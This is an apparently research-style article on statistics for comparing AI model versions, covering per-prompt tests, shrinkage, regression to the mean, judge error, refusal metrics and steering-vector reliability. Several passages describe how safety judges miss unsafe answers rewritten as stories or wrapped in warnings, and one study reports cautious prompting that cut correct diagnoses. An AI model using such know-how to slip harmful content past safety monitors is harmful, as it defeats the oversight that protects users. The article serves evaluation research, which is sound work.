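The number of answers limits which changes can be detected after any correction. With five answers per version, the smallest possible p-value is 0.008, for a prompt that goes from never failing to always failing. On a test of 200 prompts, Benjamini–Hochberg would flag nothing unless at least 32 prompts had changed that completely. It is more efficient to sample a few answers to every prompt, pick out the prompts that look most changed, and then collect perhaps 50 new answers to each of those from each version. The final test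 should use only the new answers, for reasons given below.

### How big was the change?

A significance test doesn't give a good estimate of the size of a change. The largest observed changes are partly due to chance. *Shrinkage* corrects for this by moving each prompt's estimate toward the average for all prompts. Araujo and colleagues give the example of a doctor who has never treated a particular patient and should go by the average result in other patients. If the doctor had run an extremely long series of trials on that patient, the other patients' results could be ignored. Between these extremes, a weighted average of the patient's own results and the other patients' average does better than either alone.

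The simplest version for paired differences is

shrunk difference = net change + w × (observed difference − net change)

where w is the share of the variance in the observed differences that isn't noise. In the ten-prompt table, the unsafe rate rose from 28% to 48%, a net change of +20 points. The differences have a variance of 0.318, and the spread of the answers within each prompt accounts for only 0.029 of this, so w is 0.91. Prompt 1 moves from +90 points to about +84, and prompt 6 from +50 to about +47. The changes were so large that the estimates barely shrink.

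In case C, where all 200 prompts improved by 5 points, noise would account for nearly all of the variance, so w would be close to zero. A prompt that seemed to get 30 points worse would have an estimated change of about −5 points, which is correct.

Using one weight for all prompts is crude, because noise depends on the failure probability. A *beta-binomial* model handles this by treating the failure probabilities as draws from a common distribution, which it estimates from all the prompts. If that distribution had the U shape that Wang found on tests of correctness, and the average unsafe rate were 20%, a prompt with no unsafe answers out of ten would get an estimate of 1.8%. *Don’t Pass@𝑘* proposes a similar Bayesian method for comparing models, and considers a prior in which all success rates are equally likely. That prior doesn't change the ranking of models, but it would give a single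 safety prompt with no unsafe answers out of ten an estimate of 8.3%, which is far too high if most prompts never fail. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that a beta-binomial model fitted its results on agent tasks better than a plain binomial one.

Shrinkage reduces the average error, but it can hide a prompt that really is unlike the others. A prompt that goes from zero unsafe answers to four might be a new jailbreak that works 40% of the time. The shrunken estimate helps an evaluator judge the size of a typical flagged change, but the evaluator should still read those four answers.

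### A test borrowed from psychotherapy

Cacioli's study of version updates takes another route to labelling single items. It uses the *Reliable Change Index*, or RCI. According to Blampied, in *Reliable change and the reliable change index*, Jacobson and colleagues introduced the concept of reliable change in 1984 to work out how much a patient's score has to move before measurement error is an unlikely explanation. The index is

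RCI = (score after − score before) / S<sub>diff</sub>

where S<sub>diff</sub> is the standard error of the difference. A value beyond ±1.96 counts as a reliable change.

Cacioli treated each question as a patient, using 2,000 questions drawn equally from the physics, law, psychology and economics parts of MMLU-Pro. Each model answered every question ten times at a temperature of 0.7. To estimate measurement error, Cacioli randomly split each question's answers into halves and checked how well the halves agreed, which gave a reliability r between 0.966 and 0.996. Each model's error is SD × √(1 − r), where SD is the standard deviation of scores across questions, and the errors of the two versions combine into S<sub>diff</sub>.

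| | Llama 3 to 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% to 38.6% | 44.9% to 47.7% |
| Net gain | 1.6 points | 2.8 points |
| Questions that reliably improved | 11.0% | 15.3% |
| Questions that reliably got worse | 10.3% | 12.7% |
| Churn (sum of the two rows above) | 21.3% | 28.0% |
| Smallest change that counts as reliable | 0.167 | 0.107 |

Churn here means the share of questions with a reliable change, not the share with a different label on a single answer. Cacioli predicted before collecting the data that most questions would show no reliable change, and this held for both updates. The net gain of two or three points was the difference between much larger gains and losses. Cacioli recommends that developers report churn alongside accuracy.

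### Problems with the count

Scores based on ten answers move in steps of 0.1, so both thresholds in the table count a question as reliably changed if its score moved by two answers or more. Because S<sub>diff</sub> reflects the average noise over all the questions, this is a weak requirement for questions the model is unsure about. If the probability of a right answer is 0.5 both before and after, the rule flags the question 50% of the time, compared with 1.3% for the exact test. If the probability stays at 0.1, the rule flags it 24% of the time.

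High reliability doesn't prevent this. The two halves agree well mainly because questions differ enormously from one another, so their agreement is weak evidence of how precisely ten answers measure any one question. Cacioli suggests that three answers per question are enough because they give a reliability of 0.90. Three may be enough to tell hard questions from easy ones, but the exact test shows that they can't establish that an individual question changed.

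Psychologists have had similar trouble with the index. *Comparison of false positive and false negative rates of two indices* (Ferrer-Urbina, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) simulated patients who had not changed on average. In samples of 25 with normally distributed scores, the index flagged 14% to 30% of them as changed. The expected rate was about 5%, though the two-sided cutoff used implies about 10%, which is still below the observed rates. The paper attributes the excess partly to methods that understate measurement error. *When (Not) to Rely on the Reliable Change Index* (McAleavey, 2021) argues that researchers often miscalculate the index and that its main fault is missing real changes, not flagging false ones. Adding shrinkage seems to help with both problems. *Including Empirical Prior Information in the Reliable Change Index* (Chalmers and Campbell, 2025) found that it generally improved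 the false-positive rate and increased power, but introduced a small bias.

Leaving out the questions that scored zero, or ten out of ten, in both versions causes a separate problem, because a question that began at zero stays in only if it improved. Suppose 100 questions have a 5% chance of a right answer in both versions. About 60 of them would score zero out of ten in the first version. In the second, about 24 of those would get at least one right answer and stay in the analysis as apparent improvements, and the other 36 would be dropped. Similarly, a question that began at ten out of ten stays in only if it got worse. So the pattern of hard questions improving and easy ones getting worse is not good evidence of anything the updates did.

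The Llama counts are also inconsistent. Churn of 21.3% on 2,000 questions is 426 questions, but the percentages for the 952 questions left after the exclusion rule add up to 591. Cacioli probably used two different thresholds. Llama 3 got 906 questions wrong every time and 524 right every time, so its scores have a standard deviation of about 0.43 across all 2,000 questions. With that value, the formula gives a threshold near 0.21 instead of 0.167, so a question would need to move by three answers instead of two to count as changed. The reported averages are consistent with the 426 being the questions that moved by three or more. If so, the two-answer rule in the table would put Llama's churn at 30%, not 21%. For Qwen, both calculations give a two-answer rule, and the counts match.

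Cacioli's check against chance doesn't show how much of this is noise. Cacioli shuffled the version labels 1,000 times and compared the real counts with the 95th percentile of the shuffled counts. For Qwen, that percentile was 299. The 306 improvements exceeded it and the 254 deteriorations did not, so Cacioli concludes that shuffling alone could have produced that many deteriorations. But tossing a coin to decide the direction of each of the 560 changes also gives a 95th percentile of 299. This suggests that each shuffle swapped a question's ten old answers with its ten new ones as a block. If so, shuffling could reverse a change's direction but not alter its size, and the check can only test whether improvements outnumber deteriorations. The two counts add up to 560, so they could not both have exceeded 299.

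For Llama, the percentile was 229, which fits the count of 426. But Cacioli compared it with 321 improvements and 270 deteriorations, which come from the count of 591. Using the count of 426 for both gives about 220 improvements and 206 deteriorations, neither of which exceeds 229. A better test would have been to shuffle the 20 individual answers to each question between the versions, which would show how many questions cross the threshold when nothing has changed.

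### What remains of the finding

Much of the result still holds, because many of the changes were far larger than the threshold. By Cacioli's figures, about 300 Llama questions and 470 Qwen questions moved by four answers or more. Assuming a U-shaped distribution of question difficulty, a rough estimate from the reported consistency of the answers is that 30 or 40 questions would move that far between two runs of the same Llama model, and fewer than 20 between two runs of the same Qwen model.

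The Qwen changes clearly went both ways. Among the 652 questions that Cacioli kept, the average absolute change in accuracy was 0.67, for a total equivalent to about 437 questions. The net gain was equivalent to 56 questions (2.8% of 2,000), so gains must have totalled about 246 and losses about 190. This calculation needs no threshold, and noise could account for only a small part of either total. For Llama, the same calculation gives gains of about 164 and losses of about 131, with a larger contribution from noise.

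The differences between subjects also hold up in part. Llama 3.1 had only 0.66 improvements for every deterioration in physics but more improvements than deteriorations in the other three subjects, while Qwen 3 had a ratio of 0.80 in law and gained elsewhere. Noise and the exclusion rule each flag unchanged questions equally often in both directions, so neither would systematically push one subject's ratio below 1. However, Cacioli's significance tests show only that the mixture of improved, unchanged and worse questions varied by subject (p < 0.001 for both updates), which could be true even if no subject got worse overall. A paired test of accuracy within physics and within law would be more direct. Llama's result in physics is more convincing than Qwen's in law because its ratio is further from 1.

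Cacioli's study is decent evidence that a small average gain can hide large real changes on individual questions, at least in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The figures of 21% and 28% depend too much on the threshold to be benchmarks for other updates.

### Why failed prompts pass on the second try

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering each of 100 prompts unsafely on any run. In one run, about 30 of them will get an unsafe answer. The team rewrites the system prompt, reruns those 30, and finds that 21 now pass. That is the number to expect if the new system prompt does nothing, since each of the 30 already had a 70% chance of passing, so it isn't evidence of a 70% success rate. If the team had also rerun the 70 prompts that passed the first time, about 21 of them would have failed, leaving the overall unsafe rate at about 30%.

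This is *regression to the mean*, in which items selected for an extreme first result have, on average, a less extreme second one. *The mean side of the force* (Senn, 2022) illustrates it with the lung function of 150 asthma patients, measured twice before they received any treatment. At the first measurement, 43 patients had readings below 1.5 litres, which counted as extremely poor. If doctors had followed up only those 43, they would have seen 6 rise above that threshold and nobody fall below it, because they wouldn't have remeasured anyone who could have fallen. In the full data, 8 patients fell below it.

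The same thing happens with current models. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) tested unchanged models twice on the same problems. On one set of 18 flawed problems, which a model should reject, Anthropic's Opus 5 rejected 9 in the first run and 8 in the second, but gave the same verdict on only 11. In the second run, it must have caught 3 of the 9 flaws it had missed in the first, and missed 4 of the 9 it had caught. A team that retested only the misses would have concluded that its changes had fixed a third of them.

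The size of the effect depends on how consistently each prompt fails. If the unsafe rate is 20% because a fifth of the prompts always fail, none of those prompts will pass a retest by luck. If every prompt fails one time in five, 80% of the prompts that failed the first test will pass the retest. With Wang's U-shaped distribution, the figure would be 40%. *Regression to the mean* (2005) makes the same point about medical data. The effect there grows with measurement error and is more noticeable when researchers follow up only a group selected by its first measurement.

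Common tools make it easy to select in this way. The evaluation tool Promptfoo has an option, described in *Command line*, to rerun only the tests that failed in a previous evaluation. This is convenient for debugging, but the resulting pass rate does not measure improvement. Promptfoo's *Retry Strategy* describes a safety-testing feature that adds earlier failures to later tests and can combine them with newly generated cases. The mixture is better for finding problems because the new cases can reveal new failures, but the pass rate on the old failures is still inflated.

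### When a benchmark is built from old failures

A benchmark can have the same selection built into it. OpenAI's *GPT 5 6 August Updates*, a safety document from August 2026, describes a set of difficult conversations built around cases that OpenAI's existing models had not yet handled ideally. OpenAI chose these cases because earlier tests had become too easy, and it warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. The document's figures for older models come from the latest versions of those models, so they can differ slightly from the figures published at launch. If OpenAI collected new answers for these figures, that removes the part of the bias that comes from unlucky answers.

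Sampling new answers from both versions can't remove all of the bias that comes from building a benchmark out of the old version's failures. Suppose each version fails on 100 of 1,000 prompts, every time, and 50 of those prompts are the same. Both have an unsafe rate of 10%, but on a benchmark made from the old version's 100 failures, the old version fails 100% of the time and the new one 50%. There is no noise in this example, so new answers would give the same result. The new version really is better on 50 of the benchmark's prompts, but it is worse on 50 others that the benchmark leaves out. Drawing on the failures of several older models, as OpenAI appears to have done, should make the bias smaller than in this example. A team that builds a test from one model's failures and then compares that model with its successor will get nearly the full effect.

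### Change depends on the baseline by construction

Regression to the mean also affects studies that retest every prompt, if they then check whether the prompts with the highest failure rates improved the most. Bland and Altman described this false trend, which arises because the first score is part of the change. For two unrelated measurements with the same spread, their formula gives a correlation of −0.71 between the first measurement and the change. *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* (Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues, 2013) describes many trials of blood-pressure drugs that reported larger falls in patients who started with higher pressure. This led to the conclusion that the drugs were more potent in those patients, but the relationship disappeared under analyses that seemed appropriate.

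If an evaluator regresses change on baseline for an unchanged model, the slope will be −k, where k is the share of the variance in the first scores that comes from noise. For the same U-shaped distribution as before, k is 0.5 with one answer per prompt and 0.09 with ten. So with one answer per prompt, prompts that failed the first time will seem to improve by 50 percentage points relative to those that passed.

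Chiolero and colleagues compared several corrections in simulations of children's body mass index. Bland and Altman's remedy, plotting change against the average of the two scores, answers a slightly different question, because it relates change to the midpoint and not to the starting value. Blomqvist's method was right on average, provided the amount of noise was known. It corrects the observed slope b to

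(b + k) / (1 − k)

For an unchanged model, b is −k and the corrected slope is zero. Medical researchers often have only a rough idea of k, and the method gives wrong results if they misjudge it. An evaluator who has repeated answers to each prompt can estimate k directly from how much those answers vary.

### Fresh answers, every prompt and an untreated control

An evaluator who has already picked out the failures can avoid most of the bias by collecting new baseline answers. In the example with 100 prompts, ten new answers from the old version to each of the 30 failed prompts would include about three unsafe ones on average. These prompts had therefore been failing 30% of the time, not every time, and 9 failures out of 30 after the change were no improvement. The new baseline has to exclude the answers used to select the prompts. New answers also solve most of the problem with relating change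 to baseline. Chiolero and colleagues found that using a second baseline measurement makes real relationships look weaker than they are, because the second measurement is noisy too. With ten answers per prompt, the weakening is only about 9% in the U-shaped example.

Retesting every prompt is better still. It shows the 21 new failures along with the 21 apparent fixes, and it also deals with benchmarks built from one version's weaknesses, if the full set of prompts still exists. If a full rerun is impractical, a random sample of the prompts that passed gives a usable estimate of how many now fail.

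Senn's remedy for clinical trials is a control group. Patients selected for poor readings tend to improve with or without the drug, so researchers compare treated patients with untreated ones at the end of the trial, rather than with their own starting values. The control group also shows how noisy the measurements are. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026), a study of people, took the measurement error for its Reliable Change Index from the control group. This avoids relying on a reliability figure that might understate the noise.

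The control for a model is its old version, rerun on the same selected prompts at the same time as the new one. If the new version passes 24 of the 30 prompts and the old version passes 21, the estimated effect is 3 prompts, not 24. Comparing a model with a version known to be equivalent can also test the method of analysis. In *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, Kübler et al. ran their per-sample test on optimizations that provably leave a model's behaviour unchanged. The test did not flag these, but it did flag models that had degraded.

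## Can a judge's errors look like a safety gain?

Null comparisons measure noise that goes in both directions and mostly cancels in the average. A judge can also make errors that mostly go in one direction, and reruns won't average those out. They distort a before-and-after comparison mainly when the judge makes them more often for one version than for the other.

Let s be the judge's *sensitivity*, the share of unsafe answers it labels unsafe, and t its *specificity*, the share of safe answers it labels safe. If the true unsafe rate is p, then

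measured rate = s p + (1 − t)(1 − p) = (1 − t) + (s + t − 1) p

If s and t are the same for both versions, the first term drops out when we subtract:

measured change = (s + t − 1) × true change

The factor is positive for any judge that does better than guessing, so the measured change is smaller than the true change, sometimes much smaller, but has the same sign. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports that its automated judge labels 16.4% of hazardous answers as safe and 37.9% of safe answers as hazardous, which gives a factor of 0.457. With that judge, a true fall in the unsafe rate from 20% to 15% would appear as a fall from 47.0% to 44.8%. The paper therefore warns against reading its unsafe rates as precise estimates, and the benchmark grades each system against a fixed reference instead.

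Equal error rates keep a judge from creating a false gain on average, but it can still mislabel individual items. Suppose both versions answered every prompt safely. If this judge made independent mistakes on the two answers, 47% of items would look discordant, half of them as fixes and half as new failures. Mistakes on two answers to the same prompt tend to be correlated, which lowers that share a little. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) found a median correlation of 0.22 between judges' errors on two web agents' attempts at the same task. With that correlation, 37% of items would still look discordant.

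Li also shows that the judge's accuracy on the discordant items matters more than its overall accuracy, because only those items contribute to the net change. In case B, 30 fixes and 20 new failures lowered the failure rate by 5 points. If s + t − 1 were 0.5 on the fixed prompts and 0.9 on the newly failing ones, the judge would report a rise of 1.5 points, even though its errors depend only on the prompt and not on which version wrote the answer. The web-agent judges were less accurate on discordant tasks, with s + t − 1 averaging 0.55 where two agents' results differed and 0.67 on the rest.

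### When the errors change with the answers

A safety method often changes how a model writes as well as what it reveals. Suppose the true unsafe rate is 20% both before and after an intervention, and the judge never flags a safe answer. Before the intervention, the judge catches 90% of unsafe answers. Afterwards, the model adds warnings to the same harmful content, and the judge catches only 70%. The measured unsafe rate falls from 18% to 14%, which looks like a safety gain even though the true rate hasn't changed. Testing more prompts would make the measured rate more precise but wouldn't correct this error.

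The error in each measured rate is

(1 − t)(1 − p) − (1 − s) p

and the error in the net change is this quantity after the intervention minus the same quantity before. Small differences in accuracy can be enough to reverse a result. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, gives an example in which a true improvement of 2 points in the share of good answers looks like a loss of 0.25 points, because the judge is 3 points worse at recognising good answers from the new version. For a model that is rarely unsafe, specificity matters most. At a true unsafe rate of 5%, losing 20 points of sensitivity lowers the measured rate by 1 point, and so does gaining about 1 point of specificity.

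Style alone can shift a judge's accuracy this much. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) used a language model to rewrite answers as stories. A human annotator almost always gave the rewritten answers their original labels, but the share of unsafe answers that the judges missed rose by 24 percentage points for HarmBench's judge, 20 for ShieldGemma and 12 for WildGuard. Smaller changes of style have less effect. *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) added fixed text before or after 600 unchanged replies, and most of the eight judges barely changed their verdicts. Changes of tone flipped at most 2.1% of verdicts, though this was several times the noise in the affected judges. An intervention that adds a polite opening is therefore less worrying than one that changes the form of the whole answer.

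A scorer with good overall accuracy can still distort a comparison. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, asked six models about films, cities and scientists that don't exist, then compared follow-up prompts by how often the models made things up. The automatic scorer had an F1 score (a common summary of accuracy) of 0.916, but it wrongly flagged between 2.6% and 33.3% of acceptable answers depending on the prompt. With 48 answers per prompt, that spread could be chance. A direct check on 300 matched pairs gives stronger evidence. The measured rise in invented claims under one prompt was 9.3 points with the scorer, but 2.3 points, not distinguishable from zero, with a separate model used as the reference rater. Two other comparisons had the same direction with both raters.

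The bias may favour newer models. Li compared three judges' verdicts with software test results for 35 coding agents. Each judge was more likely to accept failed code from better agents, even on the same tasks. When an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved to a new scaffold and a higher-effort setting, its success rate on the tests fell by 0.4 points, but verdicts from two of the judges showed gains of 8.0 and 9.6 points. These judges assessed correctness, so the effect may be a different size for safety. But a more capable model could plausibly also write unsafe answers that are harder to recognise.

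### A clinical prompt and two judges

The clearest safety example is *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026), which gave four models 300 medical questions each, many with relevant details removed. Each model answered once with an ordinary prompt and once with a prompt that told it to list the available and missing evidence, decide whether the evidence was sufficient, and avoid a definite diagnosis or treatment if it wasn't. An answer counted as unsafe if it was overconfident given the evidence.

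GPT-5.4-nano, the main judge, labelled 49.3% of answers unsafe with the ordinary prompt and 24.7% with the new one. The 1,200 pairs included 348 fixes and 52 new failures, so chance is not a plausible explanation. But when Claude Sonnet 5 judged the same pairs, the improvement was 13.1 points instead of 24.7. Both judges labelled 3,534 answers. GPT-5.4-nano alone called 1,147 of them unsafe, and Sonnet alone called 15 unsafe.

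Physicians who didn't know the prompt, the model or the judges' labels mostly agreed with Sonnet. Two clinicians agreed with it on all 46 disputed answers that they could assess. In a separate sample of 72 answers, chosen without looking at any judge's labels, GPT-5.4-nano flagged all six answers that a majority of clinicians called unsafe, but its specificity was only 0.55.

Constant error rates can't explain these results. A judge that flags 45% of safe answers can't produce a measured unsafe rate below 45%, yet the rate with the new prompt was 24.7%. Part of the mismatch may come from the sample, which included answers to a prompt that forced the models to commit to a diagnosis. But in another sample of 120 answers, clinicians called 6.7% unsafe and the judge called 44% unsafe. Much of the measured improvement was therefore probably in answers that clinicians would have accepted with either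 prompt.

The new prompt did change the models' behaviour. By the main judge's labels, the share of answers that asked for missing information rose from 10.6% to 63.8%. Afrasyab also checked whether the judge was just rewarding the prompt's section headings. A prompt with the same headings but an instruction to commit to an answer gave an unsafe rate of 79.8%, compared with 22.9% for the cautious prompt on the same questions. This rules out the headings as the explanation, but the judge could still be more lenient toward cautious wording.

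The cautious answers also meant fewer correct diagnoses, which the safety score could not reflect because it counted declining to answer as safe. On cases with enough information for a diagnosis, the share of correct diagnoses fell by 2 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and by 58 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. These figures also come from a single automated judge, and no clinician has checked them.

### Same judge, different instructions

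A before-and-after comparison needs the same judge instructions as well as the same judge model, because rewording the instructions can change the measured harmful rate. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 versions of a judge's instructions, all with the same definition of harm, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 apply them to six models' answers to 400 harmful requests. DeepSeek V3's harmful rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% for the same answers. Even among instructions with the same structure and framing, rewording moved it by up to 20.1 points. GPT-4.1's rate moved by only 2.1 points.

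Most of this came from copyright requests, where the harmful rate varied by 39.6 points. They make up a quarter of the test, so they account for about 10 of the 12 points of variation in the six-model average. No other category varied by more than 5.4 points. An evaluator could remove much of the problem by reporting copyright separately.

Giving the judge the same wording for both versions prevents a change of instructions from looking like a change in the model. But the choice of wording can still affect which model looks more harmful. GLM-5 scored 2.1 points more harmful than Claude Sonnet 4.6 with one of Zhang's wordings and 1.8 points less harmful with another. Zhang had no human labels, so nobody can tell from this experiment which wording was more accurate.

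Rewriting the definition of harm may not give an evaluator much control either. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) reports that safety judges mostly keep applying their own standard of safety when told to use another. A judge's labels can therefore stay the same when the meaning changes, even though they can also shift when only the wording does.

### Refusal is not the same as safety

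Some evaluators count refusals, while others check whether the answer is harmful, and the two measures can disagree. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared a refusal detector with Llama Guard, a model trained to classify harmful content, on 91,090 answers to harmful requests. The two methods disagreed on 9,653 answers, and in 92% of these cases the detector found no refusal but Llama Guard classified the answer as safe. Such an answer might give general information and a warning, or be too confused to help anyone.

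This matters most for methods that alter a model's fluency. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) tracked small models through five rounds of fine-tuning on ordinary instructions. For Llama-3.2-1B, the harmful rate fell between the first round and the fifth, while compliance with harmful requests rose overall. A developer could report the same training as an improvement or a loss, depending on which measure they chose.

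Judges can also label an answer unsafe when it is only incoherent. After fine-tuning on multiple-choice science questions, Qwen3-4B often answered safety prompts with a single letter, and Llama Guard labelled many of these answers unsafe. The harmful rate of the most accurate version was 48.7%, compared with 27.0% for the original model. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting a measure of coherence alongside safety. In a paired comparison, separate labels for refusals, harmful answers and incoherent answers would also help, because most developers don't want a safety method that replaces harmful answers with incoherent ones.

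### Checking the judge against people

The most direct remedy is to have people label both answers to the same prompt without knowing which version wrote them or what the judge decided. They can start with the discordant items, where the judge's two verdicts differ. In the example of the false 4-point gain, suppose there are 1,000 prompts and the same 200 get unsafe answers both times. If the judge's misses are independent, it will report 54 fixes and 14 new failures. People who labeled those 68 pairs accurately would find both answers unsafe in every pair, and the gain would disappear.

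Discordant items can't reveal changes that the judge missed completely, such as a safe answer that became an unsafe story. For those, people also need to label a random sample of the other 932 pairs. The estimate is then

net change = (D + (M / m) × C) / N

where D is the sum of the human paired differences on the discordant items, C is the sum on the m sampled concordant items, and M is the number of concordant items in the full test. With m = 100, each sampled pair represents 9.3 prompts, so one hidden new failure adds about 0.9 points to the net change. Finding none would still leave room for about 28 in the full test. The same weighting made Kaya's hand-labelled estimate imprecise.

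Concentrating checks on discordant items, where the judge's two verdicts differ, works best when the judge is fairly good. With a weak judge, many real changes are among the concordant items, and each one that turns up in a small sample carries a large weight. In Li's simulated checks of 80 coding tasks, favouring discordant tasks gave a 95% interval 15.0 points wide, compared with 14.9 for a plain random sample. Combining a random sample with the judge's verdicts on every task gave an interval of 14.2 points, only 5% narrower than the plain random sample's. A random sample of pairs is safer for estimating the net change, and the discordant items are the ones to read when looking for new failures.

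Measuring the judge's error rates once, on the old version, and using them to correct every later result can make a false gain larger. The correction formula is (measured rate + t − 1) / (s + t − 1). In the example above, it would turn 18% back into the true 20%, but 14% into 15.6%, so the false gain would grow from 4 points to 4.4. On Li's coding agents, this kind of correction made 59 of 60 comparisons worse and raised the average error from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Measuring the error rates separately for each version avoids this bias but takes many labels. When Crayton tried it with 48 labelled answers per prompt, the corrected difference was 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7.

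A second judge from a different model family is cheaper than people and can expose a result that depends on one judge's threshold, as Sonnet did in the clinical study. Agreement between judges is weaker evidence than disagreement, because judges can share a bias. A majority vote of Li's three coding judges had an average error of 4.3 points, no better than the 3.8 points for single judges. A small judge can also agree with a frontier model on nearly four fifths of answers and still under-report successful jailbreaks more than twentyfold, according to *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026).

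Human labels need checking too. Afrasyab excluded one physician's labels from a review set because the physician had called 87.8% of the answers unsafe, compared with 5.8% in another set, and had given nearly identical reasons for most of them.

### When labels are missing

Judges sometimes return no usable label, and human reviewers sometimes can't decide. Dropping those pairs is valid only if the missing labels are unrelated to the result. In one of Afrasyab's review sets, the clinicians couldn't assess 21 of 90 answers, and a disproportionate share of those were answers both judges had called unsafe.

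An evaluator can instead calculate the best and worst cases. Suppose 40 of 200 answers are labeled unsafe before the intervention, and afterwards 27 are labeled unsafe, 167 are labeled safe and 6 have no label. With no labels missing, the later unsafe count would be between 27 and 33, a fall of 3.5 to 6.5 percentage points. The intervention therefore reduced the judge's unsafe rate on these prompts, whatever the missing labels would have been. Zhang's judge failed to return 4.6% of labels overall. If that share were missing from each version, an observed gap of 5 points could be anything from 0.4 to 9.6 points with all labels included.

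Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, used such bounds in a test of whether judges notice an altered claim after a model rewrites the text around it. Rewriting raised the rate of wrongful approval by 23.3 to 60.0 percentage points across four judges, and the rate still rose under every possible assignment of the 36 missing verdicts out of 960. These bounds account only for the missing verdicts. They assume that the returned verdicts are correct and leave out uncertainty from the choice of prompts.

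## Does steering a model's activations move every input in the intended direction?

Steering suits item-by-item comparison because researchers can measure its effect on a single prompt without a judge or repeated answers. Each layer of a language model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, called *activations*. To steer the model, researchers add a fixed list of numbers, the *steering vector*, to the activations at one layer while the model runs. The weights stay the same, so an operator can switch steering off or change its strength at any time.

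The most studied recipe is Contrastive Activation Addition, which Nina Rimsky and colleagues introduced in 2023. It starts with multiple-choice questions in which one option shows a behaviour, such as a wish for power, and the other doesn't. Researchers run the model on each question twice, once with each option filled in as the answer, and record the activations a at the answer. The steering vector is the average difference over n questions:

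v = (1/n) Σ<sub>i</sub> [ a(question i, option with the behaviour) − a(question i, other option) ]

What the two runs share, such as the question's topic, mostly cancels in the subtraction. When the model is in use, each activation a becomes a + λv, where λ is the steering strength. A positive λ should produce more of the behaviour and a negative λ less, so a developer who wants a less power-seeking model would subtract the vector.

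### One slope for each item

Until 2024, researchers mostly judged steering by its average effect. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, were the first to analyse it question by question. Their score for question i at strength λ is the *logit difference*:

m<sub>i</sub>(λ) = logit(option with the behaviour) − logit(other option)

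A logit is the score a model gives a token before it converts its scores to probabilities. At a logit difference of zero the two options are equally likely, and each extra point multiplies the odds of the behaviour by about 2.7. Tan and colleagues measured the difference at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.5, and fitted a straight line. The slope of that line is the item's *steerability*. Because the seven strengths average zero and their squares add up to 7, the slope is

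s<sub>i</sub> = (1/7) Σ<sub>λ</sub> λ m<sub>i</sub>(λ)

An item is *reversed* (the paper's term is "anti-steerable") if its slope is negative, meaning that adding the vector makes the behaviour less likely on that question and subtracting the vector makes it more likely.

A continuous score shows effects that don't change an item's label. If a question's logit difference rises steadily from −5.5 at the lowest steering strength to −2.5 at the highest, the probability of the behaviour rises from 0.4% to 7.6%, but the label stays the same because the other option is still more likely. A reversed item's score may also move the wrong way without crossing zero, so a reversal is not necessarily a new failure.

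The average of the item slopes equals the slope of the average score. So, as with net change, the average score can move in the intended direction even when many items move the wrong way.

### Forty datasets and two models

Tan and colleagues tested steering vectors for Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat on 40 datasets. Most datasets contain 1,000 questions about one trait, such as an interest in science, a political view or a willingness to accept new goals. They built each vector from 40% of a dataset's questions and tested it on another 50%.

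Slopes varied widely within every dataset. On questions about accepting a neutral change of goals, they formed a single broad peak. On questions about preferring small immediate rewards to larger later ones, they formed two clusters on either side of the median. In some datasets one of the clusters was negative, and in several, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half the questions. The choice of layer doesn't seem to be the reason, since a new search over layers for the worst datasets nearly always picked the same layer. Nor does the choice of model explain most of it, because the datasets hard to steer in Llama were mostly hard to steer in Qwen too, with a rank correlation of 0.77.

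Part of the variation came from the format of the questions. Steering worked better on some datasets when the option with the behaviour was labelled A, and on others when it was labelled B. It also tended to work better when the behaviour was expressed by Yes rather than No. Tan and colleagues had balanced the training questions so that each label marked the behaviour equally often, which should have cancelled any simple bias, but the bias appeared anyway. Correcting for a model's general bias toward the letter A wouldn't help either, because subtracting a constant from every score leaves the slope unchanged.

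Such a bias can produce two peaks and a reversal rate of 50% by itself. Suppose a vector adds 0.5 points per unit of strength to the option with the behaviour and 1.5 points to whichever option is labelled A. Questions with the behaviour at A then have a slope of +2, and those with the behaviour at B have a slope of −1. Half the questions are reversed, although the vector favours the behaviour equally on all of them. An evaluator can check for this by asking every question with the options in both orders and averaging the two slopes, which gives +0.5 for every question here.

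These biases explained much of the variance in slopes for some of Tan and colleagues' datasets but left most of it unexplained for others. The multiple-choice format therefore plausibly explains some of the reversals, but probably not all of them.

### Which behaviours are easier to steer?

In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for properties of the activations that would predict how well a steering vector works. They tested only Llama-2-7B-Chat, on 36 of these multiple-choice datasets, and compared each question's logit difference at a steering strength of 1 with its value without steering. The difference moved the wrong way for about a third of the questions, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025),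 gives a fuller account.

One predictor is *directional agreement*. Each training question has a difference between the two activations, and the steering vector is the average of these differences. The cosine similarity between a question's difference and the steering vector is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Datasets with a higher average similarity had larger steering effects and fewer reversed items.

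The other predictor is *separability*. Braun projected the activations for both kinds of answer onto the line along which the vector points, and measured how far apart the two groups lay:

d′ = |mean<sub>with</sub> − mean<sub>without</sub>| / √( (variance<sub>with</sub> + variance<sub>without</sub>) / 2 )

A higher d′ also went with larger effects and fewer reversed items. Both relationships were statistically significant across the 36 datasets.

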